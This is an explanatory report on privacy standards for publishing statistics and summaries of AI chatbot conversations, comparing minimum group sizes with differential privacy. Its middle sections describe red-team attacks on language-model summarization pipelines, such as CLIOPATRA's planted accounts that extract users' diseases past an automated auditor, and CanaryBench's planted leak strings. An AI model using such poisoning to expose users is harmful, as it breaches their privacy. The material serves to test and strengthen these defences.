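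Sharing a link is a much weaker sign of consent. In August 2025, Mollaeefar and colleagues collected ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations that users had shared by link and that search engines and web archives had picked up. About 8% of the 100,342 they analyzed contained private details. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers did not count religion, politics or sexual orientation, which are hard to judge reliably. Someone who sends a link to a colleague has not agreed to appear in a dataset. The researchers decided not to publish the conversations and to delete them after the study.

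A better test of consent would be to show people the finished transcript and ask whether they would accept its publication with their name attached. A group-size rule could reasonably exempt anyone who said yes, provided the publisher removed details about other people. In its terms for later interviews, Anthropic lets participants make some choices about publication, but it promises "de-identified" responses, which are harder to produce than the raw release participants accepted in December. It also says it may analyze one person's interviews together to see how their views change.

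### Rewriting the text or generating new text

Publishers without consent to release identifiable text usually delete identifiers with software. WildChat had already been through this process when *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) ran another detector on 5,000 of its English conversations. The detector flagged possible identifiers in more than 70% of them. Many of the names came from stories, so this overstates the danger, but one flagged item was a real passport number. Almost 15% of the conversations also touched on sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that identifier detectors don't look for.

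Xin and colleagues compared deletion with more thorough methods. They gave a simulated attacker three reworded facts from a WildChat conversation and had it look for the matching record in the treated data. A model then judged how much of the original conversation that record revealed. In the table, privacy scores run from 0, where the attacker could recover everything, to 1, where it could recover nothing. Scores for the mix of topics run from 1, where the treated data kept the original proportions, down to 0, where they were as far off as if every topic were equally common. Readability runs from 1 to 5.

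| Treatment | Records matched | Privacy | Mix of topics | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.15 | 0.92 | 4.1 |
| Microsoft's tool deletes identifiers | 82% | 0.26 | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o guesses personal facts, then rewrites to hide them | 65% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| Synthetic text | n/a | 0.83 | 0.63 | 3.3 |
| Synthetic text with differential privacy (ε = 3) | n/a | 0.88 | −0.46 | 1.6 |

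Deleting identifiers helped little. Rewriting worked better, but the attacker still found the right record about two times in three, partly because the rewriting model hid only the eight kinds of fact it was instructed to guess, such as age, job and location. This method therefore also depends on someone listing in advance what to hide. The test is hard for all these methods because the attacker's facts come from the conversation itself. It represents a reader like Ruth's daughter, who already knows part of the story, better than a stranger.

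Synthetic text consists of new conversations written by a model trained on the real ones. It protected people much better, but it distorted the mix of topics, and under a strict privacy budget it became nearly unreadable. Xin and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a current model would probably write much better. Even fluent synthetic text would be a poor source for the details that make transcripts worth reading, because a researcher couldn't tell whether a real user had hidden an illness from clients or the model had made it up.

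### Giving researchers access without publishing

The last option is to let researchers study real conversations without releasing them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which the researchers could not make public, and repeated the analysis on WildChat so that others could check at least part of the work. The researchers used only WildChat data from before September 2024, because later data contained huge spikes of activity that did not look like conversation.

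Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled access, with contracts that ban identifying or profiling people and repeated tests of what models can infer from the data. Lermen and colleagues suggest that publishers test whether AI agents can identify people before any release that can't be undone. Controlled access also makes it possible to remove data when users change their minds. WildChat's creators redact conversations when users ask, but they can't redact copies that people have already downloaded.

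The main drawback of a secure setting is that the company decides who gets in. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* warns that without public data like WildChat, this information would stay inside for-profit companies. Ruth's words would still reach people she never chose to tell, although far fewer. A minimum group size becomes useful again when researchers want to take results out. They could read her message in the secure setting and publish only how many people asked about selling a business because of illness.

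## How group-size rules work on counts and summaries of AI use

Anthropic Insights, originally called Clio, is Anthropic's tool for studying conversations. It works much like a secure setting for researchers, except that a language model reads the conversations and only tallies and short descriptions come out. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wrote that formal guarantees such as k-anonymity were difficult to apply to written descriptions. They therefore used several imperfect safeguards in a row, including a minimum group size, expecting each to catch some of what the others missed.

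### What happens to one conversation

Suppose the sample includes the message from Ruth, the Nebraska vet who is hiding a tremor from her clients. First, a small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers the researcher's questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It is instructed to write at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. For Ruth it might write, "The user asked how to sell a veterinary practice before clients learn of an illness." This step removes direct identifiers and leaves much less text that later steps could leak. But it does little to hide revealing circumstances, and Ruth's message contained no names.

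Next, the system converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the answers into a chosen number of clusters. (This k is unrelated to the k in k-anonymity.) Clustering hides individuals because the later steps describe only groups. But the members of a cluster are only similar, whereas the rows in one of Sweeney's groups are identical on every quasi-identifier. Ruth might share a cluster with a dentist who has a bad back and a florist who wants to retire, and a description that fits her closely might fit them badly. When Tamkin and colleagues checked clusters by hand, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster, so a cluster that barely meets the minimum may have fewer true members than the number counted.

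The system then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, so that it doesn't publish a description of one person or of one person's many chats. For the August 2026 release, Anthropic also merged some clusters that were too small to publish separately, as the earlier example did with Ruth's and Tom's groups. Some published clusters therefore combine quite different activities.

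A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each remaining cluster. In the 2024 design, it worked from 50 random answers from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it. Its instructions were to leave out private information, be specific, and emphasize what distinguished the cluster from its neighbors. These aims conflict because the details that distinguish a small cluster often identify its members.

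Another model then rates each description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (contains nothing identifying), and the system removes anything rated 1 or 2. In the examples that guide this auditor, a request for help with the website of a named bubble tea shop gets a 2, and a discussion of someone's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5. The auditor therefore judges whether a description points to someone, regardless of how much harm identification would do. Under the standard Anthropic later set for its releases, by contrast, a sensitive subject needs a larger group.

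Tamkin and colleagues tested these safeguards on 5,000 conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the short answers. It rated almost all of the final cluster descriptions 5 and the rest 4. These results depend on the auditor's accuracy, which was 98% on a separate test of 1,237 descriptions. For the unsafe half of that test, the team inserted invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into real descriptions. The test is weaker evidence of how well the auditor catches descriptions like Ruth's, which identify people by their circumstances.

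The last step in the August pilot was human review, in which employees read every description before the outside researchers did. A person can notice that a harmless-looking phrase would mean something to a particular reader. Human review also costs more than the automated steps, which Tamkin and colleagues estimated at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

The minimum and the audit apply only when Anthropic uses the tool for research. When its safety staff look for abuse, they turn both off, and the few employees with access can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. This is necessary for catching abusers, but it means the published rule covers only what leaves the company, not what employees can see.

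### What a minimum does when a summary quotes someone

Group size offers little protection if the summary repeats something only one member wrote. Mehta (2026) measured this in *CanaryBench* by planting unique strings, including invented email addresses and phone numbers, among 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. The conversations formed 54 clusters, 52 of which contained planted strings. When the summaries quoted sample conversations, those for 50 of the 52 clusters leaked at least one string.

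Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used software to delete anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a ZIP code or a planted string. Nothing leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Mehta did not test the two defenses separately, but the figures suggest that deletion prevented most of the leaks. All 32 clusters that met the minimum contained planted strings. Only two of the original 52 had leaked nothing, so if the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of these 32 had leaked in the first run. The test was also easy for deletion, because the software was set up to recognize the planted strings. It would not have caught an identifying description such as "the only cattle vet in the county."

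The minimum mostly removed rare topics. The 22 clusters that Mehta withheld made up 41% of the topics but contained only about 7% of the planted strings, and probably a similar share of the conversations. The rule counted conversations, not people, so one person with enough conversations could have met it alone.

The summary writer in Anthropic Insights receives only the short answers, not the users' own words, so Mehta's leak rate doesn't apply to it. Distinctive wording can still get through, as it did when the Imperial College team recognized an open-source project in one of the August descriptions.

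### The August 2026 pilot

Before running its questions on Claude users' data, each outside group tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where it could compare the answers with the real text. Stanford and Oxford then studied ordinary Claude chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude's coding tool. All of the Claude data came from free users and individual subscribers, not business accounts, in April and May 2026.

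| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In all three studies, the clusters that reviewers changed were larger than average, and in Stanford's they were more than twice the average size, so a higher minimum would probably not have excluded most of them. But they may not have been privacy problems. Anthropic discussed these removals under the heading of misuse in its announcement, so many of the descriptions probably explained how people had got around its safeguards. Oxford's figures leave out the question that the company withdrew entirely.

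Anthropic's published threat model states which attackers a release must withstand and what counts as a failure. It takes its three tests of anonymity from draft European guidelines and lists four harms, all of which could happen to Ruth:

- Identity linkage would connect her to her use of Claude.
- Attribute disclosure would reveal her tremor.
- Small-group disclosure would reveal that the few cattle vets in her area include someone who is ill.
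- Organizational disclosure would reveal that her practice is about to go up for sale.

The threat model excludes facts about large groups, such as that some users are looking for work, and leaves concerns about groups to the people who approve each study. No minimum group size would have stopped the 1942 tables of Japanese Americans by city block, so under this model those people would have had to decide whether to allow them.

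Anthropic's threat model assumes that the motivated intruder described earlier also knows the whole method and has everything the company published, including the research questions, the number of conversations and the length of the sampling period. Anthropic says that it treats no part of the method as secret, yet neither its 2024 paper nor its August appendix gives the minimum group size. The Census Bureau has a reason to hide the p in its p-percent rule, but Anthropic already assumes that the intruder knows the method. By that reasoning, publishing the minimum would do little harm and would let outsiders ask whether the company had applied it.

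Anthropic also argues, mostly correctly, that comparing its studies would not help an attacker, because each study draws its own random sample. The comparison that exposed Tom, the electrician, worked because both releases covered the same nine people. Few Claude users would appear in two small samples of a very large number of conversations, though people who use Claude constantly are more likely to. Anthropic says it would reconsider the point if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time.

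The Imperial team received the clusters after Anthropic's staff had altered or removed some of them, so it tested what an outsider would see. It identified no one, which is reassuring, especially compared with what Li and Lermen's team got from full transcripts. The test covered one release and one kind of attacker, who reads published data but doesn't try to influence it.

### Why Anthropic plans a higher minimum

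Anthropic calls a higher minimum the most effective response to the Imperial team's discovery. If a cluster needed many more users, only very widely used tools could appear in descriptions. This would protect a private tool that a few dozen people share, but the project the team recognized was already popular and could pass a much higher minimum. The company also plans to change how its model writes descriptions, so that they copy fewer distinctive phrases, and to test future releases with the Imperial team's method. Those two changes seem at least as important as a higher minimum for the problem the team found.

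A higher minimum also helps individuals because of sampling. If the model that writes the summary is still given only 50 answers, it gets every answer in a cluster of 50 but only a tenth of those in a cluster of 500. In the larger cluster, Ruth's answer would have a one in ten chance of reaching the model, and would be one of 50 if it did. The drawback, which Mehta measured, is that unusual uses of AI disappear from the data first. A large increase could leave nothing to read for a researcher studying rural vets or any other small group of workers.

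### Working out a missing count

A reader can sometimes work out a figure that the company withheld. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, sorted by how frustrated the user was. If the release reports 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium," a reader can tell that the one remaining conversation is "high," even if the company suppressed that category. This works whenever the categories cover every conversation and only one category is withheld.

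Anthropic does not count this as a harm unless it leads to one of the four on its list. That is reasonable in the frustration example, because nobody suffers when a reader learns that one unknown person was very frustrated. The judgment is harder if the cluster is about selling a veterinary practice and the question is whether the owner has told clients about an illness. A rancher who saw a single leftover conversation in the category "hiding it" couldn't know that it was Ruth's. If the cluster's description also mentioned a father-in-law's practice, he could be fairly sure.

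A statistical agency would normally blank a second category instead of judging each case. The reader would then know only that "medium" and "high" together contained 30 conversations. Publishing rounded percentages for large clusters also helps. In a cluster of 1,000, figures of 70% and 29% mean the last category could hold anywhere from zero to about 20 conversations. Exact counts let the reader find the missing number by subtraction in a cluster of any size.

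### The floors in the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work, divides its counts much more finely than the pilot did. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that the tool could not analyze conversations by place, and listed this as a safeguard against misuse. Nine months later, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gave figures for more than 150 countries and every US state, based on a million conversations.

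For the next release, Anthropic's *Data Documentation* gives minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country. These minimums make more sense as protection against unreliable statistics than as privacy rules. Anthropic applies them at a late stage, when it combines the usage data with outside figures, and does not apply them to the raw file. They also count conversations rather than people, and a hundred conversations could come from ten people. Conversations are a sensible unit for reliability. A percentage estimated from 200 randomly chosen conversations has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points, and one estimated from 100 has a margin of up to about 10.

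The floor for regions would protect very few people by itself. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 kinds of work task, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Suppose that Fier, a county in Albania, had 100 conversations with the same mix. About 76 would be spread over the remaining tasks, so most tasks that appeared at all would appear once. A full table would show Fier's residents that someone in the county had asked for help with a particular task.

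A separate privacy filter has to prevent this. The documentation gives the minimums that protect the dataset's statistics, but no number for the privacy filter. It uses the label "not_classified" both for data that Anthropic removed for privacy and for data it could not classify. This shared label makes it harder to work out the size of hidden groups, because subtracting the published categories from the total leaves a remainder that mixes small groups Anthropic hid with conversations it couldn't classify.

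Anthropic protects some data more strongly by publishing no geographic breakdown of traffic from businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude. But its consumer data keeps getting more detailed. Earlier reports each drew on one week of conversations, while the June 2026 report used continuous sampling, which let Anthropic show that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. and requests for recipes around 6 p.m. These are harmless facts about very large groups, but each further division by hour or place leaves fewer people in each figure, and a minimum for a whole country's total doesn't limit how finely the company can divide that total.

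European rules for search data handle this better by applying the minimum to the smallest unit. The scheme that makes Google share its data requires at least 1,000 signed-in users for each combination of day, language, location and device type, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026).

### When one person controls many accounts

A minimum number of accounts protects people only if the accounts belong to different, genuine users. Accounts that an attacker controls still count toward the minimum, so a cluster can pass with only one real user in it, and the cluster's description then describes that person.

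Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested this danger on their own copy of Clio, so no Claude user was at risk. They wrote 100 artificial medical chats, each containing a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease, and mixed them with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

Against a copy running on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the chats, and nearly every answer was correct. On Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the instructions, the attack named a disease for only 17 of the 100 people but was right every time. Someone who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone would have been right 22% of the time.

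Larger samples protected people better. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on Claude models named a disease for 26 people in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8 in a sample of 10,000 and 2 in a sample of 100,000. Anthropic's August studies used 250,000 each, so the rate would probably have been even lower. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even two certain exposures are a serious breach, because a privacy promise has to hold for every user, not just most.

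The automated audit did worse than the other safeguards. It flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had confidently extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top rating on the grounds that they contained no names or locations and that age and gender were common information, so it overlooked quasi-identifiers. In a separate check of the first step, before any attack, the Claude model had left the disease in 49% of its short answers and the person's gender in 53%.

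Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its August appendix, Anthropic called this kind of attack possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward." An outsider would learn the research question and sampling period only after the study ended. The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a huge volume of traffic, form a tight cluster, and get past the automated audit and human reviewers. Outside researchers know more about a study, but they can't run the tool themselves, and staff first see what their questions produce on WildChat.

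Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this defense, because a researcher in the program, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. They add that malicious users reportedly already send AI systems enormous numbers of conversations, citing Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. They argue that an audit is most useful when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one. They also write that Anthropic's report did not consider this threat, which is only partly true. The appendix considers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but not someone who does both.

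In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues reported that Anthropic had used Clio to find networks of automated accounts, including one that produced spam for search engines, and had removed them. One operator can evidently run many accounts, and Anthropic catches at least some of these networks.

Anthropic's best argument is that it samples conversations at random. In the experiments, the target's conversation was always in the data, but in a real study it might not be. If Claude users had 100 million conversations during the sampling period (an invented figure), a sample of 250,000 would have a 1 in 400 chance of including any particular conversation. Even if Ruth had discussed her tremor in twenty conversations, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be about 5%. An attacker who wanted to expose Ruth in particular would usually fail, however many accounts they controlled.

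That protection is weaker when a study is narrow. Anthropic's tool can limit a sample to conversations on one subject, as it did for politics before the 2024 US election. A study would have to start from a far larger sample to end up with 250,000 conversations about veterinary medicine, so Ruth would be much more likely to be in it. Her risk therefore depends on the study's design as well as the minimum group size, and a release standard that set only the minimum would apply the same rule to a study of all users and a study of vets.

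A higher minimum would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need more accounts. Counting only accounts with some sign of a separate person behind them, such as a paid subscription or a long history, would make it harder still, but would exclude many real new and free users. OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT use published only results that covered at least 100 users, and planted accounts could inflate that count too. But its models sorted messages into fixed categories instead of writing descriptions, so one person's details were much less likely to appear. Annamalai and colleagues had more confidence in formal guarantees, which limit how much any one conversation can affect the result, whoever owns the other accounts.

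## Adding noise under a stated privacy budget as an alternative standard

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists proposed in 2006, sets a condition on the method that produces a figure, whereas a minimum group size tests the finished figure. The method must include some randomness, and each possible result must be almost as likely without any one person's data as with it.

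In the notation that Annamalai and colleagues use, a method M satisfies differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. The worked examples below set δ to 0. If both ε and δ are 0, the two probabilities are equal, so the result reveals nothing about anybody and is useless. As ε grows, a reader can learn more about Ruth, the Nebraska vet, because her record was included. The guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows, even if the reader planted most of the accounts.

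### One count at two budgets

Suppose 12 chatbot users in one part of Nebraska, including Ruth, asked about their own health last month. Medicare's minimum of 11 people would let the company publish the exact count. A neighbor who already knew who else had asked would then know that Ruth had too.

Under differential privacy, the company adds a random number to a count before releasing it. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the company can draw the random number from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy budget. The distribution peaks at zero and is symmetric, and the chance of an error larger than t in either direction is e^(−εt).

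| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise | 1 | 10 |
| Range that holds 95% of published figures | 9 to 15 | −18 to 42 |
| Highest the neighbor's suspicion can rise from 50% | 73% | 52% |

The last row is the worst case. The neighbor knows about the other 11 and thinks it equally likely that Ruth did or didn't ask. Under the formula, the published figure can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise makes the figure useless for a group this small, but for 12,000 users it would usually cause an error of less than a quarter of one percent.

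Suppose the company counts conversations, and each user can contribute up to 50. Removing Ruth could lower the count by 50, so the noise needs a scale of 50/ε. Then 95% of errors would be at most 150 conversations at ε = 1, and 1,500 at ε = 0.1. If the company kept the smaller noise, the guarantee would cover each conversation separately, and Ruth's ε would be 50 times larger. With an ε of 0.1 per conversation, hers would be 5, enough for the neighbor's suspicion to rise from 50% to 99%.

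The company can avoid this by counting people, or by counting only a few conversations from each person, which understates heavy use. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes another approach, in which the publisher sets the noise per action so that 99% of users reach a chosen level of protection, while the most active 1% get less. Adding inactive users to the dataset weakens the guarantee, because the 1% then includes more of the active users.

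### What repeated releases cost

Every further release about the same people uses more of the budget. Under the simplest rule, the ε values add up, so two releases at ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2.

Suppose the company publishes the count of 12 every week for 100 weeks, adding new noise at ε = 0.1 each time, and the count covers the same people throughout. Each figure has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 14, but the average of all 100 has a typical error of 1.4, the same as a single release at ε = 1. A publisher keeping a budget could anticipate this loss of privacy, because the 100 releases have a total ε of 10.

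A minimum group size applies to each release separately and doesn't track how much the releases reveal together. All 100 weekly counts would pass a minimum of 11, and each of the two files that together exposed Tom, the electrician, met its own minimum. To prevent such exposure, a publisher using a minimum has to compare each release with every earlier one, whereas a publisher using a privacy budget only has to add up the privacy loss from each release. Adding the losses also works when a reader combines releases from two companies, although nobody then caps the total.

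A company can publish some figures without using more of its privacy budget. If each person appears in only one state, a count for Nebraska and a count for Kansas, each at ε = 1, use 1 of the budget in total, rather than 2. Anything the company computes from a figure that already contains noise, such as a chart or a rounded percentage, uses no more of the budget.

A privacy budget, like a minimum group size, would not have protected the Japanese Americans whom the Census Bureau counted by city block in 1942. A publisher also cannot release a single transcript under differential privacy, because the whole result depends on one person.

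### The 2020 census

The United States Census Bureau is the best-known national authority to have adopted the method. It did so after its staff tried to rebuild individual records from the published 2010 tables, which the Bureau had protected by swapping the records of some similar households.

Published statistics can together reveal each person's age, even if none does so alone. Suppose a census block has three residents, two women and a man. The tables give an average age of 40 and a median of 36 for all three, and an average of 31 for the women. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 62, so the man is 58. The median must then be one woman's age, which makes the other woman 26.

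The Bureau did this for the whole country and linked the results to commercial databases. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that the Bureau could re-identify more than 52 million people, about one in six of those counted. Some demographers replied that guesswork would have produced many of the same matches, because the residents of many blocks are the same race and similar in age. That objection has some force, and an outsider without the original records could not have known which matches were right. But Title 13 forbids publishing anything that lets a reader identify a person, and the Bureau could hardly ignore a result of that size.

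The Census Bureau left the state totals that decide seats in Congress exact and added noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts. In June 2021 it set a total ε of 19.61 for that redistricting data. The formula then gives a bound of e^19.61, which is more than 300 million, so the guarantee alone rules out very little. In practice, the protection came from dividing the budget among many tables and levels of geography, so that any one block's figures received only a small share.

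Critics said that the noise made the data unusable, a serious concern because the figures also help determine how trillions of dollars in federal funding are distributed. Redistricting researchers worried that the noise would make it harder to draw districts of nearly equal population, which mapmakers build from blocks. Random errors in the blocks of a congressional district mostly cancel out, but a town council ward has far fewer blocks, so its errors cancel less. In March 2021 Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. A panel of three federal judges declined to stop it that June, and the state later dropped the case.

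The method's opponents succeeded five years later, when the Commerce Department banned noise in the Bureau's products. The published order gave no reason, according to NC OSBM (2026), North Carolina's state budget office. The Census Bureau later cited concerns that noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trusted.

The ban has exceptions. Hart reports that guidance from July 2026 still allows probabilistic rounding, in which, for example, a count of 12 becomes 10 three times out of five and 15 the other two. This also changes figures at random, but the Bureau classes it as coarsening. Staff need approval for each product that uses it and can't use it for the 2030 census. Data on employers and workers will keep its noise for now because about a dozen states require noise in their agreements to supply the records.

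Accounts of the damage differ. Hart, who attended the Bureau's public session in August, reports its leaders' assurance that no product will end. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, which relies on audience members' notes, reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire data sets. Both could be true if a survey continues while some of its files disappear.

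The Bureau has not yet said how it will measure disclosure risk without a privacy budget. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves review closer to the standards of 1980, which the Bureau found insufficient when it simulated attacks. The order binds only the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so it would not stop a regulator from requiring AI developers to add noise. But it shows how quickly a new administration can discard a method that rests on agency policy rather than statute.

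### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI already publishes under a privacy budget. In the notes to the first version of Signals, its public tables on ChatGPT use, OpenAI set ε at 2 and δ at 1/N, where N is the number of messages that users in its sample sent in the period. The budget covers 24 sets of figures, such as topics by age group and month, taken together.

OpenAI worked out the noise from the most that one message could change. A message counts in at most 21 of the 24 sets, because it can't come from both India and the United States, and OpenAI's weighting counts it as at most 1.5 messages in each. The combined effect is 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. OpenAI then reduced the noise because it had sampled only some of the messages, and an attacker can't be sure that a given message is in the sample. If s is the share it sampled, it could calculate the noise with a larger value,

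ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s).

If OpenAI had sampled one message in 100,000 (an invented share), ε′ would be about 13.4. The guarantee would still be 2, but most of the protection would come from the sampling rather than the noise. OpenAI's description of the procedure gives this formula but not the share it sampled or the final noise level, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation.

The guarantee also covers each message rather than each person. For someone who sent 50 messages in a month, the formal limit is an ε of 100, which provides practically no protection. Sampling protects that person better, because the sample contains only 100,000 messages a month from a service with hundreds of millions of users.

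Publishing data for the same months more than once can weaken the privacy guarantee. The October 2026 version again starts in July 2024, so it covers months for which OpenAI had already published data. If OpenAI reprinted the earlier noisy figures, there was no additional privacy loss. If it drew new noise at ε = 2 for each of three versions, the total ε for a message from 2024 would be 6. The first version's notes set no limit on the total across versions.

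OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) doesn't mention noise or a privacy budget (ε), though it shows growth only for languages with at least a million active users. In its February report on Signals, OpenAI also wrote that differential privacy can "guarantee that the underlying data cannot be reverse-engineered", which is too strong a claim for any ε above zero.

### Urania

Google applied the idea to written summaries, for which Tamkin and colleagues had thought formal guarantees too difficult when they built Clio. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model writing a summary has no access to the conversations.

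Suppose Ruth's conversation is in the data. Like Clio, Urania uses a model to condense the conversation and then groups it with similar ones, but Urania adds noise to the clustering. It then counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count and drops the cluster if the result is too small. Next, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. For Ruth these might be "illness", "small business" and "sale". Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise again and passes only the most frequent ones to a second model, which writes the summary. Ruth's conversation can't cause "father-in-law" to appear in the summary unless the term is on the list and survives the noisy count. Clio depends on a model following an instruction to leave out private details, while Urania's guarantee would hold even if the model didn't follow one.

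Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The table shows the combined budget for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics that survived |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
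| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest of the four budgets to 300 at the strictest. Yet a model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries to the other system's 62% to 70% of the time, possibly because summaries based on a few common keywords are more focused. This preference is weak evidence of quality, since the judge gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 on average in a separate test.

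Google has since used Urania on real users' conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. They reported about 800 clusters under a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ at zero. At that level, the results could raise a neighbor's suspicion about one conversation from 50% to at most 51%. For a user with 50 conversations in the data, ε would be at most 2. The summaries can still be vivid, and one cluster is titled "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

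The budget is far stricter than any in the 2025 tests, yet the study kept more clusters than the strictest of those tests. Scale probably explains much of this, because the same noise matters less in a larger dataset, and random sampling from Gemini's traffic lets the study meet the same budget with less noise. However, Tucker-Ray and colleagues wrote that noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. They also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations "for additional privacy protection", so they combined a budget with a minimum group size.

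The methods in both papers protect a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem. Other groups are working on similar tools, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that offer a formal privacy guarantee.

### What an inspector could check

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its advice for judging claims like these, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST gave the lack of standards as a reason for the work, with the example of a vendor promising that its software makes re-identification impossible.

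When it announced the draft, NIST drew the parts of a privacy claim as a pyramid, with ε at the top and exposure during data collection at the base, and advised examining every level. Exposure during collection matters a great deal for OpenAI and Google because both companies hold the original conversations, even if they add noise to the results. Both also chose to protect single events rather than whole users. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226* reports that NIST regards protection for single events as weak and protection for a whole user as the safest default.

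An inspector with access to user accounts can check a minimum group size by counting. Noise is harder to check because a single noisy figure looks like any other number. The inspector would need the code, the sampling rate and a record of every release. Running the code a thousand times on a test count of 12 would show whether the results spread as widely as the stated ε requires, which would catch missing or insufficient noise but not every mistake. The company also couldn't safely publish the random numbers it drew, since anyone who had them could subtract the noise.

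Adding noise under a stated privacy budget allows much more openness than the Census Bureau's p-percent rule, which works best when the agency hides p. A company can publish ε, the code and the size of the noise without weakening the guarantee. A regulator could therefore require a public record of each release, with its budget and the running total. The entry for Tucker-Ray and colleagues' release would need more detail than their paper gives, since its privacy accounting is three sentences long and omits the sampling rate.

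### Who would choose epsilon

The privacy budgets already in use differ widely. The Apple figure comes from a list on *Ted is writing things*, a blog by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, and covers a feature that learns new words from iPhone keyboards. The last column ignores δ.

| Release | ε | What the budget covers | Highest a 50% suspicion could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's image study | 0.04 | One conversation | 51% |
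| OpenAI Signals, first version | 2 | One message | 88% |
| Apple's keyboard words | 16 | One person's data for one day | Over 99.9% |
| 2020 redistricting data | 19.61 | One census record | Over 99.9% |

These limits describe the worst case, and real attacks usually do much less well. The releases also can't be ranked by ε alone, since a person may send hundreds of messages but fills in one census form. If a law required only that ε not exceed 2, a company could comply by protecting each message separately or by starting a new budget every month. The law would also have to specify the unit of protection, the period the budget covers, and whether later releases count against the same total.

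Hart argues that choosing ε, the privacy budget, is a policy decision that the Census Bureau had long passed off as a technical one. The point applies equally to OpenAI and Google, whose staff now decide how much risk their users bear. Replacing a minimum group size with a privacy budget would make that decision more precise, but the companies would still make it.

### What small groups lose

Suppose 100 rural counties each have three users who asked about selling a business because of illness. A minimum group size of 11 would suppress all 100 figures. With noise at ε = 1, each county's figure would have a typical error of 1.4, which is large for a count of three, but the sum of the noisy figures would differ from the true total of 300 by only about 14. A company could publish the national total under either rule. The noisy figures would also let a researcher add up any set of counties, such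 as those more than two hours from a neurologist.

Beth Jarosz, a critic of the noise ban, told Michigan Public that data on rural communities may be impossible to publish under the permitted methods. Adding noise therefore seems better for counts of small groups, as long as readers know how large the errors are.

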